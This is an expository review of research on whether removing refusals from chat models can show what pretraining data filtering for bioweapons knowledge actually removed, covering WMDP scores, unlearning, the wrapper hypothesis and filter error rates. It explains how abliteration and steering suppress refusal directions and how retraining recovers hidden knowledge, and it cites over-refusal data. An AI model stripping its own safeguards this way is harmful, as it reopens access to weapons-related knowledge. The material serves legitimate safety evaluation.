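# Removing refusals as a test of what pretraining data filtering removed

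## Missing knowledge and suppressed knowledge

Pretraining data filtering means removing chosen material from the text a language model learns from, before training starts. One aim is to keep the model from learning things that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers also commonly train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a user who gets no useful answer can't easily tell which measure is responsible. Anyone who can download a model can alter it until it stops refusing, but no such alteration brings out a fact the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 blog post from the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, argues for filtering on the grounds that a model ignorant of bomb-making is little help to a bomber even if it never refuses. Refusal removal, which is any change to a model that stops it declining requests, might therefore also test the filter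 by showing what the model still knows.

### Four reasons for a failed answer

A model that refuses a virology question or answers it wrongly may never have learned the fact. It may also know the fact but decline to state it, or fail to produce it because of how the question is worded. Or someone may have edited the model earlier and damaged it, so that it now does badly on the whole subject. Missing knowledge is knowledge the model never acquired, while suppressed knowledge is anything the model knows but does not show in its answers, including when it refuses or when the question is badly worded.

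A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer sets the weights by training the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. Post-training is later training that shapes how the model behaves, including when it refuses requests. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge that a model already has. When the model answers a question, its weights stay fixed, but it computes intermediate numbers, called activations, that change with every word.

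A badly put question can make a model fail even when it knows the answer, and this is easy to underrate. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the harmless example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that gets this wrong may have no record of the fact. Or it may be able to complete a sentence about where Oasis first played, and fail only because the question gives the venue and asks for the band.

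To distinguish missing knowledge from knowledge that a model has stored but cannot recall, Calderon and colleagues gave 13 models the opening of a Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the fact in question. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of a model's gradable answers were right on either of two tasks built on that passage. They counted it as known only if the model met the same threshold on all four ordinary questions about it, two in each direction. Across 2,150 facts, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98% but could not recall 25 to 33% without intermediate reasoning. That reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly.

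Developers have good reason to train models on Wikipedia, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much hazardous material a model stores. But the gap between storing and recalling facts also applies to hazardous material. The gap was widest for obscure facts, and specialist weapons-related knowledge is obscure. A wrong answer to a plainly worded question is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, even if nobody trained it to withhold answers.

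Unlearning methods that change a model's weights can severely damage its general ability as well as remove the targeted knowledge, a risk that *K-Bench* (2026), an unlearning benchmark, notes for all these methods. Such a model will fail an exam on hazardous biology, but it will probably fail one on history too, so careful studies also report scores on unrelated subjects.

### WMDP and the chance level

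Much of the research on hazardous knowledge relies on one exam, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues released in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It consists of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The exam is a proxy because publishing questions on real weapons knowledge would itself be dangerous, so it tests knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of that knowledge. Li and colleagues counted 4,157 questions, while later work such as *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives 3,668. Each has four options, so guessing should score 25%, the chance level.

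Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The low score is the one that matters for judging a filter, and their reading of it holds only if the model answered as well as it could. A model that refuses questions does not meet that condition. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) gives scores on the biology part, WMDP-Bio, of 88.4% for Meta's own Muse Spark, 88.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 90.1% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It gives only a dash for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, because that model refused too often. If a model picked wrong options instead of refusing, its result would be much easier to mistake for ignorance.

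A model can also score above chance without the knowledge being tested. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance*, the paper behind EleutherAI's post, that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. A filtered model that scores 40% on the full test may therefore know nothing of what the filter was meant to keep out. To address this, they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. They also built a 1,076-question version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives.

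One advantage of multiple choice is that it can detect knowledge that an open question would miss. Calderon and colleagues found that models struggled to produce the answers to reversed questions but recognised them in a list as readily as the answers to direct questions.

### When knowledge counts as absent

Researchers mean different things when they call knowledge "erased" or "removed". Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, classes an ability as concealed if some prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased if none can.

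This standard suits someone who uses the model only through a chat window, but nobody can try every prompt, so "not recoverable by prompting" means only that the prompts somebody tried didn't recover the knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) notes that some jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get around a model's safeguards, may fail where others would succeed. It cites an unlearning method that withstood many automated attacks but failed against hand-written ones.

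Deeb and Roger ask for more. In their definition, knowledge is gone only when the weights no longer depend on it. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has fully removed the information if and only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

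where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In other words, had the founding year been 1949, the unlearned weights would have come out no different, apart from the randomness of training. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess from general knowledge.

Deeb and Roger estimate this quantity for a real model by light retraining. They take facts that the model is supposed to have lost, chosen so that learning some does not help it guess the others. They retrain the model on some of these facts and test it on the rest. A score well above chance means that the model still contained the tested facts, since the retraining did not teach them. A score near chance makes it likely, though not certain, that they are gone.

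A further criterion is whether the fact was ever in the training data. If it never was, and nothing else in the data reveals it, the weights cannot depend on it, and Deeb and Roger's definition is met automatically. The second condition may not hold. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless documents that pass a filter, and cites work in which models inferred a surprising amount from scattered hints. Filters also let through some documents they should remove. The criterion can also fail when the fact was in the training data, because the model may never have stored it. Only someone with the training data can apply the criterion, which for a modern model means searching hundreds of millions of documents.

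The same model can pass one of these standards and fail another. Alongside WMDP, Li and colleagues published an unlearning method now usually called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which trains a model so that its activations are disturbed on hazardous text but mostly unchanged on other text. Dingeto counts RMU as erasing knowledge, since prompting does not restore the ability. Deeb and Roger tested RMU and other methods by retraining the unlearned models, which recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy on held-out facts with every method. They concluded that most of the information was hidden, so by their standard an RMU model's knowledge is suppressed.

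Dingeto does not dispute that light fine-tuning can bring back some of the knowledge, so the two papers disagree less about the facts than about what "erased" means, but safety claims depend on that meaning. Resistance to prompting may be enough for a model that people can reach only through a company's chat service, but it is not enough for one that anyone can download and retrain. "Erased" in Dingeto's sense also does not mean "never learned", because the paper's test, which reads activations for signs that the model recognises the right answer, finds no such signs in either case.

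### The wrapper hypothesis

Jain, Kirk and colleagues offered one explanation of why later training so often hides knowledge without deleting it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), they proposed that fine-tuning mostly leaves the abilities from pretraining in place and adds a small transformation on top, which they called a wrapper. If $f$ is the original ability and $g$ is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$. The ability seems from the outside to have changed or vanished, but $f$ is still there.

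Jain and colleagues tested the idea on models simple enough to analyze in detail. In one set-up, they built in the ability to count how often a certain symbol occurs in a string, then fine-tuned the model to count a different symbol. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could get the right answer by counting the old symbol and adding a constant, which is the wrapper. When they removed a few weights or neurons, the old ability often returned. A simple classifier could still recover the original model's answers from the activations, and further training on the original kind of data restored the ability within a few steps. They saw similar results in language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

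Counting symbols is much simpler than virology, and the experiments covered only fine-tuning that adjusted the weights far less than pretraining does. The claim was also that fine-tuning *rarely* alters the underlying abilities, which allows for exceptions. Still, later work on large models has mostly supported it. Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have undone even purpose-built protections within several hundred steps of further training. The hypothesis predicts that a model that refuses still has the knowledge intact. Filtering should be different, because a model that never read the material has no knowledge for refusal training to suppress.

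### What developers disclose about their filters

Outsiders would have much less to work out if developers published what their filters removed. O'Brien and colleagues looked at the developers of leading models that had mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content. None gave precise details of what they filtered, how they did it, how much they removed or how they judged success. The wording in OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 is typical. It mentions classifiers that help keep out harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors, but gives no quantities. Anthropic described a filtering experiment of its own in August 2025, but that description is not an account of the filter used for a released model.

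Casper and colleagues took the most downloaded 2025 open-weight model family from each of ten organisations, as of October 2025, and searched the documentation for any mention of choosing training data with safety in mind. They found a mention for six of the ten. The documentation for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 had one to three sentences on the subject, and that for IBM's Granite 3.3 had a section. Some of these passages concern later stages of training, not pretraining. DeepSeek-R1 was among the four with no mention, though its developer may still have filtered the data. O'Brien and colleagues found filtering effective in their own models, while other researchers found it ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues note that precise comparison is hard when model cards omit how much data the filter removed.

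Meta's 2026 documents also give few details about data filtering. In a public post about its safety work, Meta wrote that its protections start with filtering the data the model learns from. The section on chemical and biological safeguards in the April report on Muse Spark covers refusals, resistance to jailbreaks, deterrence and monitoring of users, but does not mention a data filter. Meta writes there that it is withholding the full list of safeguards, and explains elsewhere in the report that disclosure would weaken them. EleutherAI suspects that the industry's silence about pretraining has more to do with competition and fear of copyright lawsuits. The model's score of 88.4% on WMDP-Bio shows that, whatever the filter removed, the model can still answer most questions of that kind.

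Developers have less of this problem when they test their own models. For Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July, the testers could use a variant of the model that had never gone through refusal training, so that refusals would not mask what it could do. They had no such variant of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and its chemical and biological scores are missing again. Outside researchers lack such a variant of nearly every model. If a developer has released the weights, researchers can try to make one by removing the refusals from the released version.

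## What filtered models no longer know, and what they can still do

Before removing refusals from a filtered model, it helps to know how such a model behaves if it never learned to refuse. To find out, researchers train one model on filtered text and another on the full text, keep everything else the same, and test both before any refusal training. A clear gap between the scores must then come from the filter. Few such pairs are public, because someone has to train each model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs under a computing contract worth $476,000, and their models are still far smaller than the ones most people use.

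### How a filter works

Developers can't read hundreds of millions of documents, so they use programs to estimate what each one is about. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built against hazardous biology is unusually well documented. It uses a word list to pick out documents that might be on the subject, scores them with a classifier, and removes those that score above a threshold.

The word list came from 15,231 scientific papers in a collection that Li and colleagues had published with WMDP as examples of what a model should not learn. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted terms that rarely occur in ordinary text, then checked whether each one pointed to the subject on its own. A term stayed only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in these papers rather than in papers on general biology. The final list has 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of them went straight into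 the training data, including about 92% of the web pages.

The classifier is ModernBERT, a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents to score texts from 0 to 1, with higher scores for texts more likely to be on the subject. Almost all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but web pages on the subject can also be news articles, lectures or exams. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite papers in those forms and added the results to the examples. They split long documents into pieces and excluded the whole document if any piece scored above the threshold.

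O'Brien and colleagues set their classifier's threshold very low, at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents from the last part of the training data. The same classifier with a threshold of 0.5 removed 2%. The whole filtering procedure took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) filtered without a word list. They scored every document with a small language model that they had fine-tuned to recognise information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their threshold of 0.939 can't be used to judge whether their filter was more lenient than another, because different classifiers' scores are not on the same scale.

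### Errors in both directions

In one test, the word list that O'Brien and colleagues made for filtering caught 98% of the unwanted documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it caught were unwanted (its precision).

Even the 44% figure overstates how well the word list works on the open web, because over a third of the documents in that test were on the subject, a far higher share than on the web. A sample of about 75,000 web documents that the word list had caught gives a better estimate. Llama classified only about 8,500 of them, or 11%, as on the subject. If those classifications are right, a filter that uses the word list alone removes nearly eight harmless web documents for each one it is meant to remove.

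Even with a recall of 98%, the word list can miss many documents in a web corpus of about 410 million. If both rates hold across the whole corpus, the list removed nearly 4 million documents on the subject and missed about 80,000. These are rough estimates from small samples, but they give an idea of why filtered data can still mention the subject.

Missed documents matter more when a model learns quickly from a few examples. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to keep out. They left varying shares of the Spanish stories in the training data, and the benefit of filtering shrank quickly when even a few got through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar pattern when they randomly flipped some of their classifier's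 decisions. A small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective, while further errors did less additional harm. They also note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. A filter that judges whole documents would probably let most of those pages through.

A developer can lower the filter's threshold to catch more unwanted text, but this also removes more harmless text. Rathi and Radford think this can be worth it for a large enough model, because an aggressive filter removes nearly all the unwanted text but leaves enough harmless text for the model to learn what it needs. But in their experiments, the most aggressive filters also made the models worse at everything else.

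It is hard to tell in advance which filter will work. Chen and colleagues first compared their classifiers on test documents written by a language model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, scored highest, with 0.96 on a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.94 for the small fine-tuned model. Sonnet was too expensive to run on everything, so they tried it as a second check on top of the small model. The model they trained on the resulting data answered hazardous questions slightly better than one trained on unfiltered data. They explain this by saying that real web pages differ from the invented test documents.

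The word list came from the WMDP document collection, but a substantial share of the WMDP questions seem to rest on knowledge from elsewhere. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning, searched the collection for keywords from each correct answer. It found at least one keyword for 93% of the biology questions but for only 46% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A filter could therefore remove everything that resembles the collection and still leave some of the questions answerable.

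### What the paired models scored

Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, topping up the filtered set from a larger pool. On the hazardous questions from WMDP, accuracy fell from 33.7% without the filter to 30.8% with it. They call this a 33% reduction, although 2.9 percentage points is only about 9% of 33.7. The reason is that they count only the part above chance:

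$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67.$$

The filtered model lost about one third of the unfiltered model's above-chance score. Subtracting chance is sensible, but it leaves a small denominator, which makes the percentage sensitive to the 0.4-point uncertainty in each accuracy. If both accuracies are off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%. The unfiltered model was also weak, so there was little knowledge for filtering to prevent a model from learning. The filtered model showed no significant drop in general knowledge, exam-level chemistry and biology, prose or code.

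O'Brien and colleagues worked with stronger models. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, a stage called annealing, contained more scientific papers and question-and-answer material. The strong filter used only the word list in both stages and removed 8.42% of the documents in the first and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter was identical in the first stage but added the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%. The researchers replaced the removed text so that all the models were trained on the same amount.

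| Accuracy (chance is 25%) | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| 405 questions that other models can answer from the options alone | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The remaining 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 questions with each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, an exam in 57 general subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

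Refusal training cannot explain the low scores, because these models had none. O'Brien and colleagues left out instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests and often to decline some. The annealing data did include 8.4 billion tokens from Flan, a collection of exercises phrased as instructions, but they added it to familiarize the models with exam-style questions.

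The weakly filtered model most likely lacked knowledge rather than practice with exam questions, although the filter might have removed many biology exams. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained both models further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, which they also filtered with the word list. On the 868 questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the weakly filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%, which left the gap at nearly ten points.

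These filtered models are the clearest reference cases for missing knowledge. Researchers can use them to check whether a test can tell missing knowledge from suppressed knowledge, since there is little doubt about the right answer. The choice of version matters, because the same team also released filtered models with circuit-breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. In those versions, any knowledge that got past the filter may also be suppressed.

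### Reading a multiple-choice score

On the full WMDP-Bio exam, both filtered models scored below 46%, the score from always picking the longest option. The options also contain clues other than length, since the three models that O'Brien and colleagues used to screen the exam got between 50% and 55% right from the options alone. All three were right on 405 questions, about a third of the exam, and removing those leaves the 868 questions.

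The strong filter lowered the model's score by 24 points on the 405 questions that supposedly require no knowledge, and by fewer than 9 on the rest. Many of the 405 may be easy for a model that knows some virology, or spotting the odd option out may itself take some knowledge of the subject. Either way, screening them out removed real evidence of the filter's effect along with the guesswork.

The screening probably also left in some questions that models can answer by guessing from clues. It removed a question only if all three models got it right, so clues that worked for only two of them are still there. The filtered models scored 34 or 35% on the remaining 868 questions, which is above chance by about six times the margin that luck would usually produce. The excess could come from leftover clues, documents that the filter missed or general biology knowledge, but the score alone isn't enough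 to distinguish these.

Scoring each answer separately, without showing the model the full list, removes more clues. The model's choice is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length. O'Brien and colleagues had to drop 197 questions that make no sense without the list, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. In this format, both filtered models scored within the range expected from chance. By Chen and colleagues' measure, the strong filter removed all of the above-chance score in this format, compared with 46% on the full exam.

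The models could still know a fair amount about the subject and score near 25%, since the unfiltered model scored only 36% in this format. Calderon and colleagues found that models often recognise an answer they cannot produce. Listing the options reveals too much, and rating them separately may miss some knowledge, which is a good reason to report both results.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to make a filtered model more ignorant of biology by mixing deliberately false documents on the subject into the annealing data, but this often raised its WMDP scores. If the documents were as wrong as intended, the model can't have learned correct facts from them. The researchers suspect that reading text about biology made the model better at exploiting clues in the questions. A model that gains a few points on WMDP after some change has therefore not necessarily gained knowledge.

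### Medicine as a harmless stand-in

Rathi and Radford tried to keep medicine, rather than a hazardous subject, out of their models while leaving biology in, because they considered the two about as hard to separate as dangerous and useful science. Medicine was also practical to study because many exams exist and fairly small models can learn some of it. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

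Document filtering removes a whole page if the classifier finds it medical. Token filtering keeps the page and filters only the medical words and phrases in it. One version, removal, replaces them with placeholders. The other, loss masking, leaves them in as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. When both methods reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering reduced biology knowledge less, since it doesn't discard a whole page about growing vegetables because of one sentence on food poisoning.

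To express how much a model has lost, Rathi and Radford use effective compute. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training. They measure how badly each model predicts medical text, a number called the loss, and work out how much compute an unfiltered model needs to do equally badly. If $C$ is the compute spent on the filtered model, $\ell$ its loss on medical text and $C_0(\ell)$ the compute at which unfiltered models reach that loss, then the slowdown is

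$$\frac{C}{C_0(\ell)}.$$

The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. With token removal, which removed only the medical words, the fraction was less than 1/7,000.

Such ratios look more dramatic than the differences in loss behind them. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, roughly as $\ell \propto C^{-\alpha}$ with a small $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, for example, a loss 40% above the unfiltered model's would mean a slowdown of about 30 times, and a loss 2.4 times as high would mean one of about 6,000 times. The 7,000 is the less certain of the two results. The models span only about two orders of magnitude in compute, so an unfiltered model with a seven-thousandth of the largest one's compute would be smaller than any of them, and the figure presumably depends on extending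 the curve below the smallest model trained.

After training in the multiple-choice format, the filtered models scored near chance on an Indian medical entrance exam and on questions from the US licensing exam. Their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine did not drop noticeably. Rathi and Radford also turned some models into simple chatbots and asked them common health questions. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the token-filtered models' answers were about ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A chatbot that lacks knowledge can thus give fluent but nonsensical answers, with no sign of reluctance.

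A model can also refuse to answer a question that it could not have answered anyway. Rathi and Radford trained the chatbots to decline health questions and answer everything else. The models whose training data had medical words removed then declined new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more ordinary requests. Document filtering worked less well, as that model declined ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Still, the token-removal result means that a refusal is no evidence of hidden knowledge, because the model needs only to recognise the subject as unfamiliar.

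In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered medicine out of educational web pages, removing a fifth of all tokens. They then measured each model's loss on the correct answers to exam questions, which is higher when the model gives those answers a lower probability. For their largest model, with about a billion parameters, document filtering raised this loss by 1.27 for medicine, 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for general subjects. The loss for biology rose about a third as much as for medicine, although they wanted to keep biology. When a filtered model does badly on a neighbouring subject, the filter may be responsible even if nobody meant to remove that subject.

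Filtering reduces larger models' performance more, at least within the range of sizes that researchers have tried. Rathi and Radford found this in medicine, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found it in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same pattern in models trained on protein sequences, with and without those from viruses. Both kinds of model improved on viral proteins as they grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, but the unfiltered ones improved faster, so the gap widened.

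### Answering with the passage in view

All of these tests measure what a model remembers. To see what a model could do with the same facts in its prompt, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a paper from the WMDP collection. An expert should be able to answer from memory, a layperson should find the questions hard, and anyone who has the abstract should find them trivial. They then tested the models on the questions with and without the abstracts.

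When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. The filter had kept the models from memorizing the facts, but they could still find a fact in a technical passage and apply it to a question. Their training data still included plenty of general biology and English, and the task needs little else.

By contrast, the models with circuit-breaking often failed even when the passage contained the answer, because the safeguard disrupts how they process the subject. An open-book test can therefore distinguish two kinds of failure that look the same in a closed-book test. A model that fails without the passage but succeeds with it probably lacks the fact, or at least cannot recall it. If it fails both times but can read other technical passages well, something is interfering with how it processes the subject. A model with ordinary refusal training might decline both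 times, so the comparison works best after refusals are removed.

Testers have to be careful with hints, because a correct answer may come from background material in the prompt or from a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can give a model a search tool could also search without the model, so the model may add little in that case. They also suggest that a company could offer everyone a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge only for users it trusts.

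### Working out what the filter removed

A model might also reconstruct a missing fact from text that the filter had no reason to remove. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) demonstrated this kind of inference with harmless puzzles in which no single training document contained the answer. In one, the documents gave only the distances between known cities and an unnamed one, and the model could identify the unnamed city as Paris. In another, a model shown only the results of individual coin flips could determine whether the coin was biased.

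The Paris result is weaker evidence against filtering than it may seem. The model had already learned about Paris, including roughly where it is, and only had to work out which city the new label referred to. A model trained on data with a whole area of virology filtered out has no such knowledge to connect the hints to. However, specialist facts often follow from general principles, which a filter leaves in the training data.

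Whether a model can infer something it never saw in training seems to depend on how regular that thing is. Grammar is very regular. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training text. The model still handled such phrases, apparently because it had seen related ones. Even for grammar, though, the evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Oba and colleagues with invented words, models learned from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

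Individual facts are much less regular, and removing them from the training text works better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite two studies in which models largely failed to learn facts about people or places after researchers removed or anonymised the names. But a third study found that models still got some facts right when the two names in a fact never appeared together in the training text. Its explanation was that some answers are likely in general and others carry over from related facts. For example, a model that has never read where a French politician was born will be right fairly often if it guesses Paris.

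Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of small models, with and without chosen facts and grammatical patterns, to test methods that trace an answer to the training texts behind it. The texts these methods ranked highest were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. If that carries over to larger models, a filter that looks for documents *about* a subject will miss some of the documents that help a model with it. Glarou and Jaggi make the same objection to filters in general, arguing that every rule for choosing documents only estimates what the model will learn from them.

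The protein models trained without viral proteins still learned something about them from the remaining data. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well their models' predictions of mutation effects correlated with laboratory measurements. Between the smallest and the largest model, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models thus achieved 36% of the unfiltered models' improvement, though the margin of error runs from 13% to 60%. Viral proteins follow the same chemistry as all others, so some of what a model learns from bacterial or mammalian proteins applies to them.

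Everyday text has even more in common across subjects. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues removed all the children's stories on a given theme from the training data, then measured how far through training an unfiltered model was when it predicted such stories as well as the filtered model did. For stories about deadlines, it was 65% of the way through. A model can predict most of the words in a story about deadlines without having trained on any such stories. This is a reason to be careful when using loss to measure missing knowledge, because much of the loss reflects vocabulary and style, which filtering barely affects.

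Consistent with these findings, Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filters seem to give lasting protection when they remove an entire field of science or engineering, but not when they target a niche topic within one. This is probably because the remaining material around a niche topic gives the model most of what it needs. Filters also do little to reduce tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models can develop these tendencies without precise information, whereas they learn exact scientific facts from a small number of documents. Their own results fit this explanation. Their filtered models did no better than chance at rating specialist answers one at a time, so anything the models had inferred from 550 billion tokens of other text did not help with that task.

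Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse once models are large enough, because very capable models might learn a filtered subject from the few documents that slip through or from a handful of examples in a prompt. The models described here have at most 6.9 billion parameters, which is too small to test this.

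## What removing refusals changes in a model

O'Brien and colleagues could treat their filtered models' scores as measures of knowledge because nobody had trained those models to refuse. Most released chat models have been trained to refuse, so an outsider who wants a comparable score has to undo that training first. How strong the new score is as evidence about a filter depends on what else changed when the refusals were removed.

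### Weights and activations

Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the model can learn anything in the new examples. Steering changes the activations while the model is answering but not the weights, so its effect ends when the tester stops applying it. Abliteration suppresses the internal signal that accompanies refusing, either temporarily in the activations or permanently in the weights. Neither steering nor abliteration trains the model on text about a subject, so they can't teach it virology.

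A model's activations at any one point form a long list of numbers, and researchers call a fixed pattern across that list a direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) starts from the 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) qualifies that finding. It compared eleven sets of requests that a model might refuse, including harmful requests, incomplete ones and ones beyond the model's abilities, and found a distinct direction for each set. Two of these directions typically had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But strengthening any one of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction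 mostly affected how the model refused.

The test only works if removing refusals leaves knowledge intact, and there is some evidence that the two are separate. The research institute Ai2 publishes intermediate versions of its OLMo-3 model, so Reblitz-Richardson could track how the activations for moral content developed. Their pattern formed during pretraining, and the finished chat model's version still had a similarity of 0.76 to it. The refusal signal had a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest counterpart before post-training, so post-training created most of it. This fits the wrapper hypothesis, but the evidence comes from one model and concerns morals, which are very different from laboratory facts.

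### Right answers and wrong answers

Suppose a model refuses a set of questions, and after a tester removes the refusals, it answers far more of them correctly than guessing would explain. The model must already have had the knowledge, provided that neither the prompt nor any fine-tuning examples used to remove the refusals revealed the answers.

Wrong answers are much weaker evidence. Let $A$ mean that the fact is absent from the model, $S$ that the model has stored it, and $W$ that the model answers wrongly once its refusals are gone. Then

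$$\frac{P(A \mid W)}{P(S \mid W)} = \frac{P(W \mid A)}{P(W \mid S)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(S)}.$$

A model that lacks a fact will get an open question about it wrong nearly every time, so $P(W \mid A)$ is close to 1. If $P(W \mid S)$ is about one third, the upper end of what Calderon and colleagues found in strong models, a wrong answer triples the odds that the fact is absent. A tester who started at even odds would end at three to one, which is only a 75% chance of absence. The true value of $P(W \mid S)$ depends on the model and the facts. It would be lower for a single question, since Calderon and colleagues required success on four questions about each fact, but higher for obscure facts, which are harder to recall than famous ones.

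Asking more questions helps only if the questions fail for different reasons. Clumsy wording spoils one question, and the tester can ask about the same fact in other ways. But if the model is still refusing, was damaged by the edit, or is withholding answers in some other way, that one cause can make every answer wrong, and a hundred wrong answers are then little better than one as evidence of missing knowledge.

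### Refusals that remain

The same kind of edit can work completely on one model and only partly on another. Reblitz-Richardson applied abliteration to three chat models and counted refusals on a set of harmful requests. Refusals fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in Alibaba's Qwen2.5, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Meta's Llama 3.1. No single direction accounted for refusals in OpenAI's gpt-oss. A tester who assumed the edit had worked on Llama would be grading a model that still refuses about half of such requests.

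Even when the edit works on harmful requests, it can leave other refusals in place. Joad and colleagues suppressed the direction connected with safety, and refusals of harmful requests fell sharply. The models still refused 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous, beyond their abilities or addressed to the model as if it were a person. A filtered model that never learned any virology might decline a question because it doesn't know the answer, and the edit may not remove that kind of refusal.

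Nobody seems to know how closely safety refusals and admissions of ignorance are related inside a model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction in a small Qwen model that separates declining a question from answering it wrongly. It treats this direction as distinct from safety refusal but doesn't test whether the two coincide. If they coincide, removing safety refusals would also remove admissions of ignorance, and a filtered model would start inventing answers. If they don't, the filtered model might keep declining questions after the edit, and the tester might mistake missing knowledge for incomplete refusal removal.

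Refusals also vary from one attempt to the next, so a single run without any doesn't show that they are gone. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, asked five models to translate or summarise passages from Swiss criminal rulings, repeating each request three times. In 18.9% of cases, a model refused or added a warning at least once, but it did so all three times in only 6.0%. Llama 3.3's refusal rate also varied by target language, from 13.6% for translations into French to 1.9% for those into German, although the underlying passages were the same.

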